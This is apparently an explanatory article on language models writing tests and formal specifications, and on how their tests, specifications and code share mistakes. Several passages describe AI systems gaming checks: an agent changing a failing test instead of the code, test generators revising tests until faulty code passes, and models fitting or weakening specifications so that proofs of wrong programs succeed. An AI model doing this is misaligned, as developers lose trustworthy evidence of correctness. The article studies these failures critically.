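A unit test usually pairs an input with the output that a program should return for it, so a set of tests specifies the program's behavior for only a few inputs. One test for the booking service might require a refund of 100 at hour 3 but not specify the refund at hour 4. Developers can write tests without formal notation or a proof tool, and many programs have no other specification that a computer can check.

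Language models came to write tests as well as code because they often needed many attempts to produce a correct program, and without tests a person couldn't tell which attempt to keep. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. If someone gave Codex, OpenAI's 2021 model for programming, the description of a function, it would continue with the code. On HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short Python problems, one version of Codex solved 33.5 per cent of the problems in a single attempt. For 77.4 per cent of them, at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

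### Choosing programs by agreement

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same model to write the programs and the tests. The model first generates 100 programs for a problem. It then receives a new prompt that includes none of those programs, only the problem description, an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness and the word `assert`. The model continues with lines such as `assert square(2) == 4`, and *CodeT* keeps up to 500 of these tests per problem.

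CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group gets a score:

score = number of programs × number of tests they pass

Suppose two programs for squaring a number pass the same three tests, and a third program passes a different set of four. The pair scores 2 × 3 = 6 and the third program scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT returns a program from the pair. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced the number of programs with its square root, because they considered the number of tests passed better evidence than the number of programs that agree. This improved the results.

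CodeT raised the share of problems that the strongest Codex model solved with one answer. The share rose from 47.0 to 65.8 per cent on HumanEval and from 58.1 to 67.7 per cent on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs vary so much that two of them rarely agree. The draws are separate, since no program or test influences another, but they can still share a mistake, as could the perfectly separated programmers that Eckhardt and Lee assumed. Suppose the model misreads a description six times in ten, always in the same way, and every test distinguishes the two readings. Of 100 programs and 500 tests, 60 programs and 300 tests share the misreading and score 60 × 300 = 18,000, while the 40 correct programs and their 200 tests score 40 × 200 = 8,000.

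### A misreading that won the vote

One HumanEval problem asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even. The phrase means the first number plus the last, but it is easy to misread as the sum of the whole list. For the list 2, 3, 4, the first and last numbers add up to 6, so the answer is 4, 3, 2. The whole list adds up to 9, so the misreading gives 2, 3, 4. Both readings give the same answer whenever the numbers in between add up to an even number, and many tests therefore fit both.

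Four of the model's programs misread the task and added up the whole list. They passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. The incorrect group still scored higher because it had one more program. Multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests passed gave the incorrect group 552 and the correct group 474. Using the square root of the number of programs instead gave 276 and 274.

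Such errors were common with code-cushman-001, one of the weaker Codex models. CodeT found a correct program for about 73 of the 164 problems. For another 53, the model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked a different group first. Chen and colleagues examined these 53 by hand and attributed about a fifth to ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases, missing import statements and similar issues, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. If they were right, most of the 53 failures began with a misreading, and the model wrote the tests without being shown any code.

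They also called a test *toxic* if one of the generated programs passes it and the reference solution fails it. Models that wrote less accurate tests also wrote more toxic ones. When the strongest Codex model wrote the tests for four weaker models, the share of problems solved with one answer rose by 1.8 to 15.9 percentage points. That may be because its errors differed from theirs or because it wrote more accurate tests, and the experiment does not separate the two.

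Researchers still use CodeT's agreement rule. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares a newer selection method with CodeT, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the rule to decide which generated tests to discard. If most of the programs share a misreading, the reversed rule could discard the tests that contradict that misreading. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a model writes the tests first and then the code, and after a failed test it may change either. Changing the test helps when the test is wrong, but when the code is wrong, it removes the disagreement that exposed the mistake.

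### Judging assertions with the code in view

CodeT hides the code from the model while it writes the tests, but most later tools do not. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), a survey, counts 20 approaches that use language models to generate oracles. Three quarters of them include the program under test in the *prompt*, the text that the model receives, while only 30 per cent include a specification and 20 per cent include documentation. Showing the model the program makes sense for regression tests, which only have to catch later changes, but it is riskier when nobody knows whether the current behaviour is correct.

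Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, asked models whether assertions were correct. The assertions came from tests for 24 Java projects. The code was either the original or a copy in which a tool had planted a small fault, such as changing `size > 0` to `size > 1`. The table shows how often each model accepted a correct assertion when the prompt contained the whole class and its documentation. The GPT-5-mini result comes from a later revision of the paper.

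| Model | Original code in view | Faulty code in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

A tool planted these faults, so nobody had misread a requirement. The lower acceptance rates must therefore come from the visible code. Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference.

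Descriptive names helped the models judge correctly. In a separate set of developer-written tests, replacing test names such as `shouldThrowForExistingPath` with `test0`, and variable names with `var0` and so on, reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5 to 47.1 per cent. Descriptive names give the model evidence of the intended behaviour even when the code is faulty.

The first column of the table is low for most models partly because they sometimes rejected a correct assertion as too vague. In the study, the models wrote their own assertions only for correct code, so the evidence that they follow faulty code comes from tasks where they judged assertions.

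Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had 11 models write tests from a task description together with either correct or incorrect code. On HumanEval problems, tests written with correct code caught 87.4 per cent of a collection of bugs, and tests written with incorrect code caught 75.0 per cent. On 41 bugs from real projects, where the prompts contained only code, the rates were 13.5 and 7.1 per cent, a difference of about three bugs for the average model. Even correct code does not always help. Alves, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assessment of Python Tests Generated by Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o's tests had fewer errors when it worked from a description than from correct code, while Amazon Q's had fewer when it worked from the code.

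A developer with an untested program doesn't know whether the code is correct, and so has to decide whether to show it to the model at all.

### Coding before testing

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis addressed that question in *On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026) with five models: Llama 3.3 (70B), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. They took programming tasks from three benchmarks: HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to HumanEval's 164 problems; MBPP, which has 974 problems; and BigCodeBench, whose 1,140 tasks use a wide range of Python libraries.

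The faults came from the models. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them against the benchmark's reference tests. They kept only programs that returned a wrong output, not those that crashed. They also dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, because its fault was too easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

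The models then wrote tests from the task description alone, the faulty code alone, or both, each time in a fresh conversation. A repair step fixed compilation errors but did not change the expected outputs. Many tools instead revise a test until the program passes it, but a test that the faulty program passes cannot expose the fault. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's reference program.

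Tests written from the description alone detected about 25 per cent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code detected about 14 per cent. Adding the description to the code improved results by only 1.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

The researchers also tried three prompting techniques that might make a model think harder about the code. In one, the model summarises the code before writing tests. In *chain-of-thought* prompting, it reasons step by step about the expected behaviour. In *chain-of-verification* prompting, it answers questions about its first set of tests and then corrects them. In a last setup, the researchers inserted the faulty program as the model's earlier answer, to imitate a developer who asks for a program and then, in the same conversation, for its tests.

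The table shows how many percentage points each method fell behind tests written from the description alone.

| Model | Description and code | Summary first | Chain of thought | Chain of verification | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 17.5 | 14.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 20.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 17.7 |
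| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 15.3 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 |

Every difference in the table is statistically significant. None of the three techniques consistently narrowed the gap, and chain-of-thought prompting widened it for GPT-4.1-mini compared with simply showing the model the code. The two models with built-in reasoning, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had the same problem as the others. The researchers did not try the techniques on the description alone, so it is unclear whether step-by-step reasoning helps a model that has not been shown faulty code.

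The paper gives these differences as percentages, as in "detecting 11.7% more faults on average", but they must be percentage points. The rates of 25 and 14 per cent are 11 points apart, whereas 11.7 per cent more than 14 would be less than 16. In relative terms, the tests written without the code caught nearly 80 per cent more faults. Two of the printed averages also disagree with the figures for the individual models. The last column averages 12.7, not 11.7, and chain of thought averages 14.4, not 13.4. These errors are too small to affect the result.

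### More tests and more coverage

Models caught more faults when they wrote tests from the description, but apparently not because they wrote more tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with 4,374 tests written from the description than with 7,789 written using chain-of-verification prompting. GPT-5-mini wrote fewer tests from the description than by any other method.

Line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, does not explain the result either. It was about 95 to 99 per cent for every model and method, except that it was sometimes lower when the models saw only the code. Coverage includes lines run by tests whose expected output is wrong.

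The researchers also measured how often tests *triggered* a fault, meaning that the test's input made the faulty program's output differ from the reference program's, regardless of the test's expected output. Tests written from the description had the highest detection rates but often the lowest triggering rates. So models that saw the code still found revealing inputs, but seeing it apparently led them to write the wrong expected outputs. Konstantinou and colleagues draw a similar conclusion in their 2026 paper, but they did not check the expected outputs directly.

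### Copying and misreading again

A model's tests can share an error with its code in two ways. The first is *copying from context*. Suppose a model writes the refund method for the booking service and takes "within 24 hours" to mean the last day before the event. If the owner asks for tests in the same conversation, the model may take the rule from the code and expect a refund of 100 at hour 216. The wrong program is part of the text that the model continues, so it can influence the tests even if the model would have read the requirement correctly without it.

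In a fresh conversation with only the owner's sentence, the model has nothing to copy. It may still take the sentence to mean the last day before the event, because it is likely to read it that way. This is *repeating a misreading*. If the model misreads the sentence this way 60 per cent of the time, fresh conversations will produce the same wrong tests at that rate, while copying could produce them every time.

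Starting afresh prevents copying, but the model can still repeat a misreading. The planted faults in the 2024 study involved only copying, since nobody had misread anything. In CodeT's sorting problem, the model repeated a misreading without copying it, because it wrote the tests without seeing a program. In the 2026 study, detection improved by 11 to 13 points when copying stopped. That study cannot measure the effect of repeated misreadings, because they may be present in every method it compares.

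Huang and colleagues report that models were misled less by their own incorrect code than by incorrect code the researchers had collected. This is some evidence against repeated misreading as the main cause in their data, since a model should be more likely to repeat its own misreadings than those of others. But the two sets contained different programs, which may not have been equally misleading.

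### The faults that fresh tests missed

Even when the models were not shown the code, they missed about 75 per cent of the faults. Some of these misses may be due to repeated misreadings, but others may be due to weak tests that never reach the fault, and the researchers had deliberately kept faults that are hard to reach.

The classification in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) would help separate these explanations. It sorts each test by whether it passes on the faulty program and whether it passes on the correct one.

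| Faulty program | Correct program | Type of test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Fault-revealing | The test catches the fault |
| Passes | Fails | Fault-enforcing | The test expects the faulty output |
| Passes | Passes | Weak | The test does not distinguish the programs |
| Fails | Fails | Invalid | The test is wrong in some other way |

Better test inputs would raise the 25 per cent if the faults that the models missed had only weak tests. If many of those faults had fault-enforcing tests, written by a model that had not seen the code, the same mistake would have arisen independently in the tests and the code. The triggering rates in the 2026 study do not distinguish fault-enforcing tests from invalid ones, because a test of either type can trigger a fault without detecting it.

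A fault-enforcing test may also come from a reasoning mistake instead of a misreading. To tell these apart, researchers could clarify the description, for example by listing the rules, and ask for new tests, which should contain fewer misreadings but about as many arithmetic mistakes. They could also have each model write tests for its own faulty programs and for other models' faulty programs on the same tasks. If a model's tests enforce its own faults more often, that suggests errors specific to that model. The paper does not make clear whether the one faulty program kept per task came from the model that wrote the tests or from any of the five models.

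In one part of the 2026 study, the researchers replaced the MBPP task descriptions with vaguer versions. Tests written from the vaguer versions still caught 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code. The faulty programs apparently came from the original descriptions, so this did not test a shared misreading, which would require programs and tests written from the same vague description.

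### Selected faults and small tasks

The 25 per cent detection rate covers only tasks where a model had already gone wrong, and it excludes crashes and obvious faults, which are easier to catch.

That second choice over-represents tasks on which the tests will also be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in ten is difficult, and that a model misreads difficult tasks 60 per cent of the time and the others 2 per cent of the time. A fresh attempt at a random task is then wrong about 8 per cent of the time. In ten attempts, the model almost always writes at least one faulty program for a difficult task, but does so for only 18 per cent of the others. The group of tasks with a faulty program is therefore 38 per cent difficult, and a fresh attempt at a random task from this group is wrong about 24 per cent of the time. Any study that starts from a model's own failures has this bias.

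Four of the five models are the smaller, cheaper versions in their model families, and larger models might misread less or copy less. The tasks are short and each has one complete description, unlike most commercial software. The models' training data may also have included the public benchmarks, which could help a model guess the intended behaviour from a vague description. In every case, the reference program defines what counts as the intended behaviour.

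Charoosaei and colleagues studied larger programs. They planted faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and kept faults that the projects' own tests missed. They had a model write regression tests for each change without showing it the correct version. Between 8 and 17 per cent of the generated tests were fault-enforcing, meaning they passed only on the faulty code, and between 2.4 and 4.8 per cent were fault-revealing. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 per cent of the fault-enforcing tests still passed only on the faulty code, so a developer who fixed the fault would see a test fail.

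These figures measure copying, since a tool had planted the faults. They also reflect the procedure, in which the model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code or the attempts ran out. Many test generators work this way. A developer follows the same procedure with a stronger kind of check when they have a model write a formal specification after the code and revise it until the proof succeeds.

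## 2023 to 2026: one model writing the formal specification and the program

In the full procedure, a person writes the requirement in ordinary language, and a model turns it into a formal specification, usually a precondition and a postcondition. The model then writes the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the specification. If the proof fails, the model gets the verifier's error messages and tries again. The person may see only their own requirement and a message that the proof succeeded.

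The model also writes the extra text that a proof needs. For a program with a loop, this text usually includes a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Specialists used to write it. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, mention that experts spent four person-years verifying the authorization engine of Amazon Web Services. A model's mistakes in an invariant are safe because the verifier rejects any invariant that does not hold.

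Nothing checks the postcondition in that way. If the model misreads the refund rule as the developer did, it writes the same two `ensures` lines and matching code, and the proof succeeds.

### Clover and consistency

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to catch wrong programs without a person. It uses the code, its formal pre- and postconditions (the *annotations*), and a *docstring*, the short description in ordinary language that programmers store with a function. Clover checks each pair of these texts in both directions, for six checks in total. Dafny does one by proving that the code meets the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, writes a new version of one text from another, and Clover compares it with the original.

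| GPT-4 starts from | and writes new | Comparison with the original | Correct programs that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotations | Code | Outputs on five inputs | 57 |
| Docstring | Code | Outputs on five inputs | 56 |
| Docstring | Annotations | Dafny proof that the two are equivalent | 53 |
| Annotations | Docstring | GPT-4's judgement | 60 |
| Code | Docstring | GPT-4's judgement | 60 |

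The programs were textbook exercises, such as finding the largest number in an array. Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs when GPT-4 had one attempt at each check, and 52 (87 per cent) when it had ten attempts and needed only one success. The researchers also made four wrong versions of each program by changing one or two of the three texts, and Clover rejected all 240. On 33 programs from another collection, it accepted 24, all correct, and rejected nine, of which six were wrong.

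From these results Sun and colleagues concluded that they had reduced correctness to "the more accessible problem of checking consistency". This works only to the extent that the docstring captures what the user intended. Clover requires a docstring that specifies exactly one result for every input, and the researchers left two programs out of the second collection because their docstrings were too vague. They would have had to leave out the owner's sentence about refunds for the same reason.

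The Clover paper also leaves out wrong programs in which all three texts contain the same error. It treats such a program as a correct version of a different program. That is reasonable when a person has written the docstring with care. But if a model writes the docstring from the owner's loose sentence, all three texts can describe the same wrong refund policy, and Clover has nothing else to compare them with.

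The closest the experiment came to a shared misreading was a set of 60 programs whose code and annotations had the same error, while the docstring was right. Dafny accepted all 60, and Clover rejected them all because the annotations that GPT-4 wrote from the docstring never matched the wrong ones. Going back to the description therefore exposed errors that the proof could not. But the researchers had planted these errors, so GPT-4 had no particular tendency to make them.

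GPT-4 could repeat its own misreading, and the ten attempts make this more likely. Suppose GPT-4 misreads a docstring one time in ten. If that misreading is already in the annotations, a single attempt has a 10 per cent chance of repeating it, but ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of repeating it at least once, and one match is enough to pass the check. The mathematical analysis that accompanies Clover excludes this problem by assuming that the model's most likely translation of a text almost never matches a wrong counterpart. The analysis also covers only a single check, because Sun and colleagues did not assume that the six checks were independent, and their experiments showed that the checks were not.

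Clover did well when GPT-4 wrote both the code and the annotations from the docstring alone. GPT-4 made 20 attempts at each of the 60 tasks and produced at least one correct answer for 41. Clover accepted a correct answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one. This is a fairer test than the planted errors because GPT-4 made the mistakes itself, though short exercises with exact descriptions leave little to misread.

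### Specifications written beside a wrong program

Often the code exists before the specification. Wang and colleagues, who use "misled" and "weak" for two ways a wrong program can pass, tested this case in October 2026. They took 500 programming-contest problems and 1,403 C programs that people had written for them, of which 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. They gave each of three models a requirement and one program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models, with their reasoning modes switched off, wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The researchers then used the verifier Frama-C to try to prove that each program met its specification.

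Every proof about the 903 wrong programs should have failed, and for the right reason. The table shows what happened.

| Specification for a wrong program | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the requirement, proof fails | 222 | 219 | 235 |
| Inconsistent with the requirement, proof fails | 103 | 109 | 156 |
| Misled by the program, proof succeeds | 48 | 36 | 27 |
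| Too weak to exclude the error, proof succeeds | 35 | 33 | 6 |
| Proof fails, specification not classifiable | 82 | 116 | 303 |
| Not valid ACSL | 413 | 390 | 176 |

Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification consistent with the requirement, whichever model wrote it. Wang and colleagues ran each specification on up to 40 test cases and called it consistent if the proof failed and it accepted fewer than 60 per cent of the program's wrong outputs. This standard is generous, but the estimate may still be too low. When they classified 150 specifications by hand, they found 41 consistent ones, while the automatic procedure found 29. Some of the 303 GPT-5.5 specifications that were too complex to classify may also be consistent.

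There are fewer false acceptances, 185 across the three models. In 111 of them, or 60 per cent, the model had changed the specification to match the wrong program, and in the rest it had written a specification that was too weak. Matching the specification to the program is a form of copying from context, as when models write tests after seeing faulty code, but here the result is a proof instead of a passing test.

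### What a successful proof was worth

The same three models also wrote specifications for the 500 correct programs, working from the requirement and the code. Comparing how often the proof succeeded for correct and for wrong programs shows how much evidence a successful proof gave that a program was correct. The last column of the next table is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of all programs submitted for proof are wrong.

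| Model | Correct programs proved | Wrong programs proved | Chance that a proved program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |

With GPT-5.4-mini, a successful proof lowered the chance that a program was wrong only from 50 to 39 per cent, although Frama-C worked correctly. GPT-5.5 proved the most correct programs and the fewest wrong ones, so better models may do better on both counts.

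False acceptance was most common among simple programs. Among programs without branches or loops, GPT-5.4-mini obtained a proof for 29 of the 48 correct ones and 29 of the 72 wrong ones. Among programs with nested loops, it obtained a proof for none of the 172 correct ones and four of the 307 wrong ones, so the overall rate of false acceptance was low partly because few proofs succeeded at all.

The models proved correct programs most often when they were not given the requirement. They obtained a proof 22.7 per cent of the time from the code alone, 18.5 per cent from the requirement and the code, and 9.3 per cent from the requirement and only the function's signature (its name, inputs and output type). One contest problem shows why. A rhombus of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous one. A correct program returns the number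 of cells in a rhombus of order `n`, which is `2*n*(n-1)+1`. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote the postcondition that the result equals `2*n*(n-1)+1`, and Frama-C proved it at once. Given the requirement as well, it defined the rhombus step by step, as the problem does, and Frama-C could not prove that the formula gives the same number.

The specification whose proof failed was the better one. A postcondition copied from the code would have been just as easy to prove if a programmer had written `2*n*(n+1)+1`, which wrongly gives 5 cells for a rhombus of order 1.

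Wang and colleagues compared these proofs with HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary language what is true after each part of a program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5 per cent of the correct ones and 6.4 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of all programs were wrong, about 7 per cent of the accepted ones would be wrong, roughly half the figure for programs with a proof. The comparison is rough because it uses only some of the programs, but it suggests that a model's informal opinion can be better evidence of correctness than a rigorous proof against a specification the same model wrote.

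Wang and colleagues also tried to keep the requirement and the code apart for longer by having the model work out the pre- and postconditions from the requirement alone before it sees the program. The model then revises the specification for up to three rounds, but a model acting as judge can end the revision even if the proof still fails. This raised the share of wrong programs with a consistent specification from 25.0 to 29.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best after one round of revision and then got worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in telling a specification that matches the requirement from one that matches the program.

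People wrote all 903 wrong programs, so the study does not measure how often a model's specification repeats an error in the model's own code. Contest problems are also stated more precisely than most commercial requirements. For both reasons, the specification and program are less likely to share a misreading in the study than in the four-step procedure.

### Freezing the specification before coding

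A model that writes the specification first has no code to copy it from. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a benchmark that uses this order, with 400 problems split equally among C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives a requirement and a function signature and writes the specification, which the benchmark then freezes. Afterwards the model may change the code and proof annotations such as loop invariants, but it cannot delete a postcondition or add a precondition to make the proof easier.

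A misreading can still pass from the specification into the code, because the model writes the code to satisfy its own specification. The proof then succeeds despite the misreading. Qian and colleagues therefore score the specification separately, against conditions that people wrote for each problem. Each human-written postcondition counts as covered if a group of clauses from the model's specification logically implies it, which a solver checks without using a model.

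For the booking service, the list would include `cancelled - booked <= 24 ==> refund == price`. The developer's specification does not imply this condition, so the specification would score as incomplete even though Dafny accepts the method. The score can detect a shared misreading because the list comes from someone who did not misread the requirement. Ordinary developers have no such list, and if the owner could write one, there would be little need for the model's specification.

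For preconditions, the test runs in the opposite direction, so a specification gets no credit for a precondition stricter than the requirement. But the solver may choose any group of clauses, so a specification can still reach full coverage if it contains the right precondition and another that excludes valid inputs. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that coverage does not rule out excessive constraints.

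The next table averages their published results over four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code, Qwen3.6-plus and Claude Sonnet 5) and the four languages.

| Method | Conditions covered | Programs proved | Programs proved with full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at the specification and the code | 72% | 71% | 44% |
| Same, then repair of the code after failed proofs | 72% | 80% | 47% |
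| Model lists the constraints before specifying | 78% | 66% | 46% |
| Listing and repair together | 78% | 76% | 49% |
| Reference specification supplied, one attempt | 100% | 87% | 87% |
| Reference specification supplied, with repair | 100% | 93% | 93% |

In the first row, 38 per cent of the proved programs had a specification that left out part of the requirement. Repairing the code increased the number of proved programs much more than the number with complete specifications. On the C problems, it took DeepSeek V3.2 from 34 proved programs to 60, but only three of the extra 26 had complete specifications.

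Supplying a reference specification roughly doubled the share of problems fully solved in one attempt, so most of the difficulty lay in writing the specification. The number of successful proofs may not show this difficulty at all. Kimi-K2.7-Code proved 91 of the 100 Rust programs whether it used its own specifications or the reference ones, but only 57 of the proofs that used its own specifications had full coverage.

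A program can be correct even if its specification is incomplete. For a Python function that should return x if a flag is true and y otherwise, the model's specification covered only the first case, but its code may well have handled both. These specifications are weak, but the scores do not measure how many of the programs had a fault that the missing condition would have caught. The model is also not to blame for every omission, because where a short requirement left a detail open, the people who compiled the benchmark settled it in the reference specification, which the model never received.

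### The longest string

A wrong specification can also fail safely. One HumanEval problem asks for the longest string in a list, or the first one if there is a tie. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification of this problem for Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. To express "first", the model required every position of the returned string in the list to come no later than every position of any longest string.

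Suppose the list contains "a" twice, at positions 0 and 1. The right answer is "a", but the specification then requires 1 ≤ 0. No answer can satisfy that, so no program can be proved to meet the specification, not even a correct one. A reader could easily miss the error, since it affects only lists in which the returned string occurs more than once, but a proof has to cover every list and so fails on this one.

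The case resembles the row in the table of five cases where only the specification is wrong. The error can be caught if someone investigates the failure, but that is less likely than it sounds. Yang and colleagues point out that a failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or that the prover was not good enough. They had experts write specifications for all 164 HumanEval problems and asked six models to prove that each specification accepts the benchmark's correct answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on every test case for only 50 of the 164 problems. A developer who sees so many proofs fail because the prover is not good enough may not suspect the specification.

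The developer, or a model that may edit the specification, could also add a precondition that no string occurs twice. The proof might then succeed even though nobody has verified the program on lists with repeated strings. Freezing the specification, as Qian and colleagues do, prevents this.

Yang and colleagues look for such errors by putting a test case into the specification and trying to prove the resulting statement. For the list with two copies of "a" and the answer "a", that statement is short and plainly false. The method is similar to checking the refund rule by asking about a booking made on Monday, and it also depends on someone knowing the right answer to the example.

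The models failed on these tasks mainly by writing invalid Rocq and seldom by choosing the wrong behaviour. But the prompts included a correct program along with the description, so the models had little chance to misread the task.

### Shorter statements, different mistakes

In a December 2025 essay, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Developers could state the properties they want in a *declarative* form, which describes the result without the steps for computing it, and leave the code and proof to a model. He accepted that getting the specification right would then be the hard part. Supporters of this approach can argue that shared misunderstandings matter less than they seem to, because a declarative statement is prone to different mistakes than code and is short enough for a person to read.

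An example from Yang and colleagues supports the first reason. A HumanEval problem asks for a list in which the elements at positions divisible by three are sorted and the others stay where they are. Their specification has three conditions: the output contains the same elements as the input, the elements at other positions are unchanged, and those at positions divisible by three are in increasing order. A program that loses a duplicate while sorting breaks the first condition, and a specification with no sorting steps cannot contain the same mistake.

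As with the refund rule, the form gives no such protection against a misreading. HumanEval counts positions from zero. Someone who counts from one will write code that sorts the third, sixth and ninth elements and a specification that requires exactly those to be sorted, and the proof will succeed.

Many specifications are also less declarative than the argument requires. Yang and colleagues counted how often specifications define a recursive function, which is itself a small program. Experts defined one in about 40 per cent of cases, and the three strongest models did so in 34 to 44 per cent. Rewriting the expert specifications without these functions made the specifications longer and harder to read, and fewer proofs succeeded. An author who defines a function to compute the expected answer can make the same mistakes in it as the programmer.

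Proof tools add to this tendency. Frama-C proved the rhombus formula when the specification repeated it, but failed when the specification defined the shape independently. In the benchmark by Qian and colleagues, Kimi-K2.7-Code's coverage on Rust rose from 70 to 76 per cent when it listed the constraints first, but the number of proved programs fell from 91 to 60. A developer who judges a model by its successful proofs will tend to prefer specifications that resemble the code.

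The second reason is that people can read a short specification, but a proof can require much more text. In 60 verified C programs that Fan and colleagues collected for VeriFast, a verifier for programs that manipulate memory directly, the average was 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification. These figures somewhat overstate how much people need to read, since most of the specification text usually guides the proof and a reader interested in behaviour can skip it. One of their examples, which adds a value to the end of a list, has 16 lines of code and 34 of auxiliary annotations, but its precondition and postcondition take one line each.

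Those two lines are easy to read because they leave out the function's purpose. They specify that the function receives a well-formed list and returns one, but they don't mention the new value, so a function that returned its input unchanged would satisfy them. A reader would have to notice the missing condition, which is harder than spotting a wrong one.

None of these studies measured whether the people who want the software can find errors by reading its specification. Yang and colleagues, who had years of experience with theorem provers, needed several person-weeks to write and cross-review their 164 specifications. They warn that experts also overlook subtle errors. The owner of the booking service might have an easier time checking the refund rule, because `start - cancelled <= 24` is short and uses words from her trade. She would still have to know that `start` means the start of the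 event, not of the booking.

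## 2025 to 2026: experiments on whether different models fail on the same inputs

A developer who distrusts a model's specification of its own program can ask another company's model to write it. This takes little effort, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Several experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how often different models fail on the same inputs. The researchers compared programs with programs, or answers with answers. None of them paired one model's specification with another model's code, so any conclusions about specifications are inferences.

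### The launch interceptor problem again

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents Knight and Leveson's original specification, word for word. Each agent combined a language model with a *harness*, the software through which the model reads files, runs programs and revises its work. The researchers used five harnesses (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models, and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received 15 worked examples and the function for comparing real numbers, but no hints about algorithms.

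As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main trial, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. The researchers ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a Python reference program, which they had written and checked with 82 unit tests.

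Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, slightly more than the worst student program in 1986. On 429 inputs, two or more programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. The z-statistic that Knight and Leveson had used was 29.2 for the agents' programs, so like the students' programs, they did not fail independently.

The agents' programs failed together 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio does not show that agents are more diverse than students, because the worst program fails so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected by chance. Without it, the expected number falls to about 31 while the observed number stays at 429, about 14 times as many.

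The paper's published totals are all consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs, two others failing together on ten more, and every other failure belonging to a single program. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 students' programs failed on the same input.

### A circle that was too large

Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to two of the fifteen conditions. Both test, in slightly different ways, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program can check this by finding the smallest circle that encloses the points. If the points form an obtuse triangle, the longest side is the diameter of that circle and the third point lies inside it. Many agents always used the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large for an obtuse triangle.

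The smallest circle containing the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1) has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents. Codex was the only harness whose accepted programs never failed. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65 per cent of pairs from the same harness failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different harnesses, so changing the harness made only a modest difference.

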